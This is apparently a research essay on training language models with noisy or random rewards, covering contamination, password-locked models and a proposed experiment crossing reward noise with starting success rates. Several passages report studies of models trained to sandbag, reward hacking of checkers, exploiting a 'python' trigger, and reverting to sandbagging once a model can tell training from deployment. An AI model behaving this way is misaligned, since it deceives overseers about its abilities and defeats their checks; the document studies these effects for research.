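The format-only reward in these experiments went to any response with something inside the box that Qwen was told to use for its final answer. The 13.8-point gain disappeared when the researchers withheld the reward from responses that contained the word "python". A format-only run can therefore bring out useful habits besides formatting, but it's still a necessary control. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, wrong labels did no better than a format reward.

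The choice of prompt can affect a model's score as much as training does. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent compared with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat showing the untrained model a few examples or asking it to reason step by step, neither of which requires training. Experimenters should give the untrained model the best prompt they can find, or they may conclude that it lacks an ability when it only needed a better prompt.

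### Why random rewards help at all

Researchers disagree about what causes the effect, and the answer matters for designing a noise experiment. If the effect comes from GRPO, changing the algorithm should remove it. If it comes from memorised answers, testing on new questions should remove it. If it depends on how strong the model is, it should fade on tasks the model can barely do.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability any further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20 per cent. With that limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random rewards favour and penalise each answer equally often, so without clipping their effects should average out. The researchers argue that clipping leaves a small bias towards whatever the model already does often, such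 as writing code. When they switched clipping off, random rewards brought no robust improvement, though those runs were very unstable and some improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was active for at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of an update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation compares only sizes, so it doesn't rule out a small bias in a consistent direction. The training runs are better evidence. Some unclipped runs improved in both teams' experiments, so clipping can't be necessary for the effect.

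A second explanation is that the model had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination and tests the idea on newly generated arithmetic. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of the problems and answers. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. They traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen's network, where rescaling certain neurons could raise or lower its performance on contaminated tests.

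This is good evidence that memorised answers contribute to the gains on MATH-500, but it doesn't show how much. Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, so they would have counted a question as memorised even if the model had learned to reason through it. Accuracy also improved marginally on LiveMathBench, their leak-free control. The same questions improved there with correct, incorrect and random rewards, which they attributed to formatting and latent ability. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME contests are also consistent with memory playing a partial role. On the 2024 contest, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and accurate rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 contest, whose questions were too recent to be in the pretraining data, only accurate rewards raised scores by more than 4.5 points.

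Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model is relative to the task. They gave random rewards to a Llama model already trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, although training later collapsed. A small Qwen2.5-Math model, which was weaker but possibly contaminated, had no comparable gain. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when the training questions came from AIME.

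Their theory is that random rewards do less damage when most answers are right, because there are fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. They define the damage as the credit that right answers lose compared with accurate rewards, where credit means reward above the group average. If c of the G answers in a group are right, then

expected damage = c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are right and about 0.94 when either one or 15 are right. In every case, the expected damage equals the total credit that accurate rewards would have given. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain where their improvement comes from.

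### Same answers, same rewards, different results

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of a model's answers could explain the effect. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and a later one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. On synthetic arithmetic word problems, the checkpoints started at 2.5 and 13.5 per cent, respectively.

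The researchers stored a set of answers from each checkpoint and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same rewards. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Source of the answers | Gain of the earlier checkpoint (points) | Gain of the later checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

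The later checkpoint gained more from each set. Wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference, because their number was the same for both checkpoints. Leaked test answers are an unlikely cause, since the problems were synthetic. Most plausibly, the later checkpoint had more latent ability for training to elicit.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. A model can therefore more than triple its score on arithmetic without training on any valid problems or getting any information about which answers are right, which is hard to explain as anything but elicitation.

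However, the best runs exaggerate the effect. With ordinary questions, the later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of this. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change per checkpoint ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, which a control without correct feedback is not supposed to use. A random-reward control therefore needs many runs, and experimenters should report their average and spread.

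A weak response to random rewards doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either. On ordinary questions, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from accurate rewards. Counting the difference of about 75 points as learning would be a mistake. Mao and colleagues think the model already had the relevant knowledge and needed correct feedback to use it. Starting scores can't show whether an ability is missing, since two checkpoints that both began at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with accurate rewards.

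The random rewards should also be as frequent as the noisy ones. On questions that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, a checker with error rates of 20 per cent each way will reward about 21 per cent of all answers, while a fair coin would reward 50 per cent. One solution would be to shuffle the noisy rewards within each group of answers. This would preserve the number of rewards in each group and the size of the advantages, but within the group they would have no connection to correctness.

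### Models with a hidden ability

Control runs with random rewards don't measure elicitation that requires correct feedback. To measure that, an experimenter needs a model that is known to have the ability but doesn't show it, such as the models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

To make a password-locked model, the researchers started with a strong model, such as a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek, and a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B. They first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one. They then trained a copy of the strong model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answers when it didn't. The locked model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

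The experiments covered programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. This broad recovery is a useful sign of elicitation, because a model learning new mathematics would be unlikely to pick up geometry from solutions to algebra problems.

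In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers provided accurate verdicts but no good demonstrations. In one method, they had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where Pythia-1B was so poor that a model imitating it rarely found a good solution to reinforce. When the locked model produced only random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. So a hidden ability can appear absent if the model never shows it during training.

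In a noise experiment, the locked model would receive the same noisy rewards as the model under test, which lacks the ability. If the locked model recovered its hidden ability, the rewards would be good enough for elicitation. If it didn't, the other model's failure would be little evidence about learning in particular. The comparison is fairest when both models start from the same success rate. This control is a proposal, since the password experiments used accurate rewards.

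Password locks probably make elicitation look easier than it usually is. The weak answers imitated the strong model's, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point. The lock may also be shallow, because the researchers added it to an already trained model. When they trained very small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) comes closer to the problem of unreliable feedback. The researchers trained models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore full performance with only weaker models as supervisors.

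When the supervisor was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. When it was much weaker, recovering the ability required fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on its own almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without getting better at the task. Training also failed if the model could tell training from deployment, because it could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

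Weak supervision can produce a large improvement without teaching the model anything new. Reinforcement learning with weak supervision can also fail when the model already has the ability, so a failed run with noisy rewards doesn't show that the model lacked it.

### Can pass@k reveal a new ability?

Sampling from the untrained model shows which problems it could already solve. The number of attempts per problem should match the number used in training. In their comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems and sampled 1,024 answers per step, so 500 steps would give each problem about 256 attempts. If the untrained model can solve a problem within that budget, the trained model's success on it is weak evidence of a new ability.

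They also had evidence against new abilities besides the crossover in pass@k. As training continued, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 steadily fell. Six algorithms gave similar results. For two AIME problems, a very small sample, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the untrained model, and found that they resembled solutions it was already likely to write. But a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored above the untrained model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can show improvement when a model learns from a stronger one.

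The main reply comes from ProRL (2025), a study of prolonged training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of work in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as showing that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually do this, although pass@256 fell in their own runs. Training length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, and how the training was controlled probably matters too.

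Cai and colleagues ran their own comparison on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then had a teacher model supply worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve in 256 attempts. Each model learned from these solutions, then continued with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the untrained models'.

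Cai and colleagues conclude that their method extended the models' reasoning, but it may have only elicited existing abilities. If a single demonstration can elicit a hidden ability, as the password experiments suggest, 60 could elicit abilities that did not appear in 256 samples. An increase in pass@256 is better evidence of learning than an increase in pass@1, but it can't rule out elicitation.

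Lucky guesses can also distort the comparison, because they help some models more than others. Suppose neither model can solve a problem, but the untrained one spreads its guesses evenly over 200 plausible numbers, including the right one, and the trained one always gives the same wrong number. In 256 attempts, the untrained model has a 72 per cent chance of guessing the right answer at least once, and the trained one has no chance. Training would then appear to have removed the ability to solve the problem, even though neither model had it.

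Yue and colleagues' manual check found little sign of such a difference. The trained model had a sound solution for 23 of the 25 hard school-level problems it answered, close to the untrained model's 24. The crossover also appeared in programming tasks, where lucky guesses are rare, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Experimenters could estimate the effect of luck by marking each model's answers against the key to a different problem with the same type of answer. This would underestimate luck on problems where only a few answers are plausible, so they would still have to read some of the reasoning.

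### Reading the control runs together

The table applies when all runs of the model under test start from the same checkpoint, last the same amount of time, and are repeated several times. It includes a run with accurate rewards, which shows whether the model could have improved at all.

| Noisy-reward run | Other runs and checks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Random rewards produce a similar gain | Elicitation that doesn't depend on correct feedback |
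| Score rises | Format-only rewards or a better prompt produce a similar gain | Artefact of formatting or prompting |
| Score rises | The gain appears only on tests that may be in the pretraining data | Artefact of memorised answers |
| Reward rises, but true reward does not | Inspection finds answers that exploit the checker | Artefact of reward hacking |
| Score rises more than with random or format-only rewards | The untrained model solves the same problems in a matched number of attempts | Elicitation that uses correct feedback |
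| Model solves problems that the untrained model never solved | Random and format-only rewards don't help, a few demonstrations don't produce the same gain, and the reasoning is sound | Learning |
| Score stays flat | Accurate rewards help, and the model with a hidden ability recovers under the same noise | The rewards are good enough for elicitation but not for learning |
| Score stays flat | Accurate rewards help, but the model with a hidden ability doesn't recover under the same noise | The rewards are too noisy even for elicitation |
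| Score stays flat | Accurate rewards don't help either | Inconclusive, because the training fails even without noise |

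## Crossing reward noise with starting success rates

A checker with low error rates can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose it rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the model's success rate is s, the share of rewards that go to right answers is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s))

| Starting success rate | Rewards that go to right answers | Groups of 16 with at least one right answer |
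|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | Nearly all |
| 10% | 50% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The checker is the same in every row. Plesner and colleagues point out that a checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends on how common right answers are. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an update based on 1,024 answers would reward about one right answer and 100 wrong ones.

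At that success rate, almost every group of 16 contains only wrong answers. Under GRPO, such a group has no effect on the model if the rewards are accurate or if they are all flipped together. But if each answer's reward can be flipped separately, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one wrong answer is rewarded, and GRPO then trains the model towards it.

The published experiments provide little evidence on how much a model's starting success rate changes the effect of reward noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* removed rarely solved problems before training, and Wu and colleagues' test on unfamiliar puzzles had no intermediate noise levels. Varying both factors in the same experiment would measure this directly, and existing theory gives some idea of what to expect.

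### A model of training with noisy rewards

Rad and colleagues reduce training on a question to one quantity, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If w is that share, it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, including the mistaken ones. J/σ is the gap between the average advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one. The factor w(1 − w) appears twice. It appears once because training needs both right and wrong answers to compare, and again because a small change to a model's internal scores moves a probability of 50 per cent much further than one of 0.1 per cent.

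When J is positive, w falls towards zero, so noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The paper calls this "rate, not fate", and estimates that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as long as with accurate rewards. But that estimate leaves out σ, which also changes with noise, especially when right answers are rare.

If every answer is wrong, w = 1 and the rate of change is zero. The researchers accept that such a model can't improve, and conclude that RLVR can't reliably extend a model beyond what it can already produce. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, likewise conclude that no algorithm of this class can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can supply a right answer. An experiment on noise therefore has to start with a success rate slightly above zero, and raising it from zero is a separate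 problem.

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They flipped the verdict on each answer independently and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Success after 1,410 updates |
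|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction near J = 0, as the equation predicts. But J doesn't fully explain the gains, because the third and fourth rows have the same J, yet the model gained 3.2 points with false negatives and only 1.8 with false positives. The paper links this difference to the speed of learning late in training, which can't be right because its own formulas make late training faster when there are no false negatives.

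The early part of training explains this better. On a question that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, σ is 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so the equation predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. That figure assumes very large groups, and the advantage falls to about 1.25 times for groups of eight.

The long-run prediction has weaker support. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that used faulty code tests instead of artificial flips, with J positive. As the theory predicts, wrongly rewarded answers did not become more common in any of the three model families. The theory also predicts that they should disappear, but their share fell in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. They might have disappeared eventually, but a model that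 needs unlimited training to recover from noise isn't usefully robust.

### What happens when right answers are rare

Rad and colleagues don't work out how the time to learn depends on a very low starting success rate. The derivation below is new, but it needs only their equation. Let s = 1 − w be the success rate, s₀ its starting value, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. When s is small, [w(1 − w)]² is close to s², so

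ds/dt ≈ η × (J / σ) × s²

The rest depends on σ. With accurate rewards, the share of answers that receive a reward is s, so σ is close to √s. False negatives lower that share to Js, so σ is close to √(Js). With false positives, the share can't fall below a, so σ approaches √(a(1 − a)) as right answers become rarer. Putting each value of σ into the equation and adding up the time until success is common gives three results.

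| Checker | Growth of s while it is small | Approximate time to take off |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | η s^1.5 | 2 / (η √s₀) |
| False negatives only | η √J s^1.5 | 2 / (η √J √s₀) |
| Some false positives | η (J / σ) s² | σ / (η J s₀) |

If the starting success rate is 100 times lower, training takes 10 times longer to take off with accurate rewards and 100 times longer with false positives. False negatives slow training by a factor of 1/√J, where J is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and this factor is the same at every low success rate. A checker that rejects 20 per cent of right answers therefore adds only about 12 per cent to the time.

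The difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when rewards are rare. Dividing by it magnifies the few rewards there are. Davis and Recht show that GRPO with large groups in effect maximises the arcsine of √s instead of s. That curve is very steep near zero, so the algorithm puts extra weight on rare successes. False positives remove this extra weight by making rewards common.

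If a model starts at a success rate of 0.1 per cent and has to reach 50 per cent, solving the full equation gives a training time of 63, in units of 1/η, with accurate rewards and 388 with error rates of 10 per cent each way. Noise therefore makes training about six times slower. From a start of 1 per cent, the times are 20 and 46, so noise makes training only 2.3 times slower.

The next table repeats the calculation for three checkers that all have J = 0.8. Each entry is the time to reach 50 per cent success divided by the time with accurate rewards.

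| Starting success rate | 20% false negatives | 10% of each | 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

An experimenter who tested only the top two rows would conclude that the three checkers were almost equally good. Most published experiments are in that range.

These figures assume that the groups are very large, that errors are independent of everything except whether the answer is right, that training on one question doesn't affect another, and that training uses no clipping and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that clipping makes little difference when updates are small, but the other assumptions matter more.

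A drift penalty could turn a delay in learning into a permanent failure. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the penalty pulls the success rate back towards its starting value, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. There can apparently be more than one such balance point at low success rates, although they state that there is only one. With a starting success rate of 0.1 per cent and a learning rate 40 times the strength of the penalty, the success rate rises to about 94 per cent if the rewards are accurate. If 10 per cent of right answers are marked wrong and 10 per cent of wrong answers are marked right, the equation has an additional balance point at about 0.11 per cent, and the model stops improving there. A noise experiment should therefore leave the penalty out at first, then restore it in a few runs.

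### Why group size matters

The derivation requires groups much larger than 1/s₀, or well over 1,000 answers for a success rate of 0.1 per cent, but most experiments use groups of 8 or 16. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the average GRPO update for any group size. With accurate rewards, groups of 16 answers and a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the average update is about 12 per cent of its large-group value. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of right answers when the success rate is below one divided by the group size.

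A single right answer in a group of 16 gets the same advantage whether the model's true success rate is 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, because the group is too small to show how rare the success was. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes therefore stops increasing as the success rate falls, which leaves less of it for false positives to remove. The table uses Bay and Yearick's formula, extended to noisy rewards, to give the factor by which false positive and false negative rates of 10 per cent shrink the average push towards right answers.

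| Current success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 11.9 | 1.7 |

With groups of 16, noise does only slightly more damage on average at a starting success rate of 0.1 per cent than at 10 per cent. This small difference doesn't show that noise is harmless at low success rates, because with groups this small, accurate rewards work almost as badly as noisy ones.

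The average also leaves out the effect of chance, which may be the main danger. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, all wrong answers are identical, so rewarding some of them in an all-wrong group changes nothing. A real model gives many different wrong answers, and 81 per cent of all-wrong groups would push it towards one or another. These pushes may cancel out over thousands of groups, but each one changes parameters that the model also uses for its rare right answers. Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of small groups to genetic drift, in which chance can eliminate a rare but useful gene from a small population. The typical size of this random effect shrinks with the square root of the group size. Some runs might therefore start improving while others with identical settings never do.

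A common remedy for uninformative groups would also stop working. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards any group whose rewards are all equal and samples another. This removes every all-wrong group when rewards are accurate, but it would keep 81 per cent of them if each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being scored wrongly.

A useful comparison is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Rad and colleagues note that noise then only multiplies the advantage gap by J. Noise with J = 0.8 should therefore slow training by a factor of 1.25 at every success rate and group size. However, without the division, rare successes no longer get extra weight when rewards are accurate. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions with realistic differences in difficulty, representing each question by a single adjustable number. With accurate rewards and groups of eight, GRPO brought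 the hardest quarter of questions to an average success rate of 99 per cent, and the version without the division brought them to 88 per cent.

### The proposed experiment

The experiment would train one model from four starting success rates: 30, 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. At each rate, it would combine false-positive rates of 0, 2 and 20 per cent with false-negative rates of 0 and 20 per cent. That makes 24 settings, including accurate rewards at every starting rate. The experiment includes the 2 per cent false-positive rate because even rare false positives outnumber true rewards when the model succeeds only 0.1 per cent of the time.

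Each starting rate also needs a control with the noisy rewards shuffled within each group. With five runs per setting, the total is 140 runs. Plesner and colleagues needed about 64 hours on an H100 processor for each run with models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, so 140 such runs would take about 9,000 processor-hours. A smaller model would take less time.

Rad and colleagues' code experiment comes closest to this design. It varied the two error rates separately and repeated every setting, but it reported one average over problems of all difficulties. An average of 12.8 per cent could come from problems that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, or from a few easy problems and many impossible ones. If the team kept the results for individual training problems, they could sort those problems by the untrained model's success rate and get a first answer with almost no extra work.

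The same ambiguity could undermine the new experiment. Suppose a set of questions has an average success rate of 0.1 per cent because the model solves one question in 100 about 10 per cent of the time and never solves the rest. The model would learn from the one easy question, and the experiment would not test whether it can learn from rare successes. The experimenter therefore needs to estimate each question's success rate separately. These estimates will be rough, because even 10,000 attempts produce only about 10 successes at a rate of 0.1 per cent. The experimenter should choose questions with one set of attempts and measure their success rates with another. Otherwise, many questions will stay in the low-success group only because the model was unlucky the first time.

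The noise should be artificial, because real checkers tend to make more mistakes on harder questions. Gupta and Joshi cite one checker that rejected 49 per cent of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest. Comparing easy and hard problems with that checker would change both the noise and the success rate. The experimenter should compute the correct verdicts with a program, then flip verdicts on individual answers at fixed rates.

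Lucky guesses are a less obvious source of noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* derives the advantage that GRPO gives to sound reasoning, which is proportional to the probability that sound reasoning leads to a right answer minus the probability that flawed reasoning does. This difference plays the same role as J, with lucky guesses as the false positives. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing alone would produce a false-positive rate of about 25 per cent before the experimenter added any noise. The tasks should therefore have so many possible answers that guessing almost never works.

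The learning rate may need to change with the starting success rate. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove that training converges below a certain step size and collapses above it, and that this threshold depends on the success rate and the length of the answers. A learning rate that suits a success rate of 30 per cent could be badly wrong for 0.1 per cent. The experimenter should tune the learning rate with accurate rewards at each starting success rate, then keep it fixed for the corresponding noisy runs.

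### What to measure

The main measurement would be the number of updates a run needs to reach 50 per cent success on new questions of the same kind, scored with the true reward. Final accuracy is also worth reporting, but it is harder to interpret because two runs can finish with the same accuracy after very different delays. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include runs that never reach 50 per cent by recording their time as "longer than the run lasted".

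The most important result is the interaction between noise and starting success:

interaction = slowdown from noise at low success / slowdown from noise at high success

A value of 1 means that noise multiplies the training time by the same factor at both starting rates. For 20 per cent false positives, the large-group theory predicts a value of about 6 between starting rates of 0.1 and 30 per cent. For 20 per cent false negatives, it predicts a value slightly below 1. With groups of 16, the prediction for false positives falls to well under 2. Five runs per setting could easily miss an effect of that size if results vary much between identical runs. A few pilot runs would show how many repeats are needed.

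Because the prediction depends heavily on group size, the experimenter should repeat some settings with larger groups. With accurate rewards and a starting rate of 1 per cent, a group of 256 produces about 93 per cent of the large-group update, so this is a practical setting for testing the theory. Repeating the same settings without dividing by the standard deviation would show whether the division causes the interaction.

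A final set of runs should replace the independent errors with ones that the model can learn to trigger. When Egashira and colleagues made their "python" trigger work only 80 per cent of the time, it caused a long delay instead of a collapse. At 50 per cent, the model stopped exploiting it and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that a model exploits a trigger only if doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. By that reasoning, a model that is usually right would earn less by using a trigger that works half the time, but if a model is right only 0.1 per cent of the time, its best strategy would be to use a trigger even if it works just 5 per cent of the time. If so, errors that look harmless on tasks the model can already do could cause collapse on tasks it cannot.

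### Three ways to set the starting success rate

The experimenter has to make success rare without changing anything else that affects learning. None of the available methods does this perfectly.

| Method | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose harder questions | The model | Answer length, the skills required and possibly the variety of wrong answers |
| Teach the model with a few worked examples first | The questions | How much the model knows, and how varied its answers are |
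| Hide an existing ability behind a password | The questions and the underlying ability | How the model's right and wrong answers differ in style |

Choosing harder questions is the easiest method and the closest to real use, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because a task with more steps may be harder to learn even with the same starting success rate. Experimenters should also avoid mixing easy and hard questions in one run. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a relay effect, in which easier problems keep supplying a useful signal until the next harder ones become learnable. In a mixed run, accurate rewards on the easy questions could help the model learn the hard ones and hide the damage done by noise.

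A short period of supervised training on worked examples can raise a model's starting success rate without changing the questions. The experimenter would begin with a model that almost never succeeds and save copies as its success rate passes 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 per cent. But the later copies have seen more examples, so they also know more. If they tolerate noise better, either their higher success rate or their extra knowledge could be the cause.

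An experimenter could use a password lock to vary a model's starting success rate while keeping its knowledge fixed. This would involve training a capable model to answer well in only a chosen fraction of cases, such as 0.1 per cent or 30 per cent, when the password is missing. However, the good answers might all come from one hidden mode with a recognisable style. Rewarding a few of them could then switch on that mode for every question, which would make noise look less harmful than it is.

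The methods have different weaknesses, so a pattern that appeared with all three would be fairly convincing. If the experimenter can use only one, the worked examples are probably the best choice, because they test a model whose ability really is weak and they avoid comparing different tasks.

### Matched pairs with hidden and weak abilities

In Rad and colleagues' equation, two models with the same success rate and the same checker learn at the same speed, even if one succeeds 1 per cent of the time because it has barely begun to learn the task and the other because it can do the task well but rarely does. If elicitation and learning are different processes, the reason for the low success rate should matter a great deal. An experiment could test this by training two such models with the same checker and comparing how fast they improve.

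Both models in the pair would start as copies of a model that can't do the task. The experimenter would make the weak model by training one copy on a few worked examples until it succeeded 1 per cent of the time. To make the hidden-ability model, the experimenter would train the other copy on many examples until it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, then teach it to imitate the weak model's answers, including the occasional right ones, whenever the prompt lacked a password.

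The two models' outputs should look almost the same if the weak answers come from the other member of the pair, not from an unrelated model as in the earlier password-lock experiments. The experimenter would still need thousands of answers from each model to check that they matched on success rate per question, answer length, formatting and the variety of wrong answers. Variety matters because learning in Rad and colleagues' model is slower when wrong answers are spread over many types. With the password, the hidden-ability model should still succeed about 80 per cent of the time.

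Both models would then train without the password, with accurate rewards, several levels of reward noise, and shuffled rewards. The hidden-ability model would probably improve faster than the other even with accurate rewards, so faster improvement under noise would not by itself show that it tolerates noise better. The experiment should instead compare how much noise slows each model.

Even with matching, the hidden-ability model has had more training than the weak model, and imitation may have changed it in other ways, so a difference in results might not come from the hidden ability. A third model, trained for just as long on an unrelated task and then taught to imitate the same weak answers, could help. If it behaved like the weak model, extra training would be unlikely to explain any difference between the weak and hidden-ability models. The task must also be one the original model couldn't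 do, which is hard to guarantee with ordinary mathematics or code.

### How to interpret the results

If noise caused a similar slowdown at every starting rate, even with large groups, the published results on familiar tasks would be a better guide to unfamiliar ones than the theory suggests. The same result from groups of 16 alone would be much weaker evidence, because the theory predicts that the starting rate has little effect on the slowdown at that group size.

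If the slowdown grew as success became rarer, but only with false positives, the derivation would pass its main test. This result would also mean that, on tasks a model rarely solves, a strict checker that rejects many right answers is better than a lenient one with the same J. If this pattern persisted without the division by the standard deviation, something outside the equation would have to be causing it, most likely the interference from rewarded wrong answers. A large slowdown from false negatives would also count against the theory.

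In some settings, the success rate may climb in three runs out of five and stay near zero in the other two. An average would hide this split, so the experimenter should report the share of runs in which it climbed. A split would suggest that the outcome depends on whether training reinforces a few early successes despite the noise, and that even a small number of reliable checks at the start could help.

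The matched pairs bear most directly on whether noisy rewards can teach something new.

| Weak model under noise | Hidden-ability model under noise | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Learns, with a similar slowdown | Recovers | Success rate matters more than hidden ability, and noisy rewards can build on a weak skill |
| Stays near 1%, or slows far more | Recovers | Noisy rewards are good enough for elicitation but not for learning |
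| Stays near 1% | Stays near 1% | The rewards are too noisy at this success rate for either purpose |
| Learns | Stays near 1% | The lock has probably damaged the hidden-ability model, so the pair isn't a fair match |

The table applies only if both models improve with accurate rewards and neither improves much with shuffled ones. The result in the second row would most weaken the optimistic reading of the published experiments, because a model with a hidden ability would tolerate noise as the models in those experiments did, while an equally unsuccessful model without that ability would not. The result in the first row would be the best evidence so far that unreliable rewards can strengthen a skill the model has barely begun to acquire. But the weak model would have started with a few right answers from its worked examples, so the result wouldn't extend to a skill the model lacks entirely.

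## Synthetic tasks absent from the pretraining data

To test whether noisy rewards can teach a skill that a model lacks entirely, an experimenter needs a task that can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Published mathematics and coding problems are a poor choice because many circulate online with their solutions. The experimenter can instead write a program that generates new problems, or invent a small language or game with its own rules. Either way, a program can determine whether each answer is correct.

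### Testing for memorised questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* uses the same contamination check as Wu and colleagues, in which a model continues a question from its beginning. The researchers counted how often the model completed the question exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the questions exactly and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly on five tests, the last two of which appeared after the Qwen model's release.

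| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

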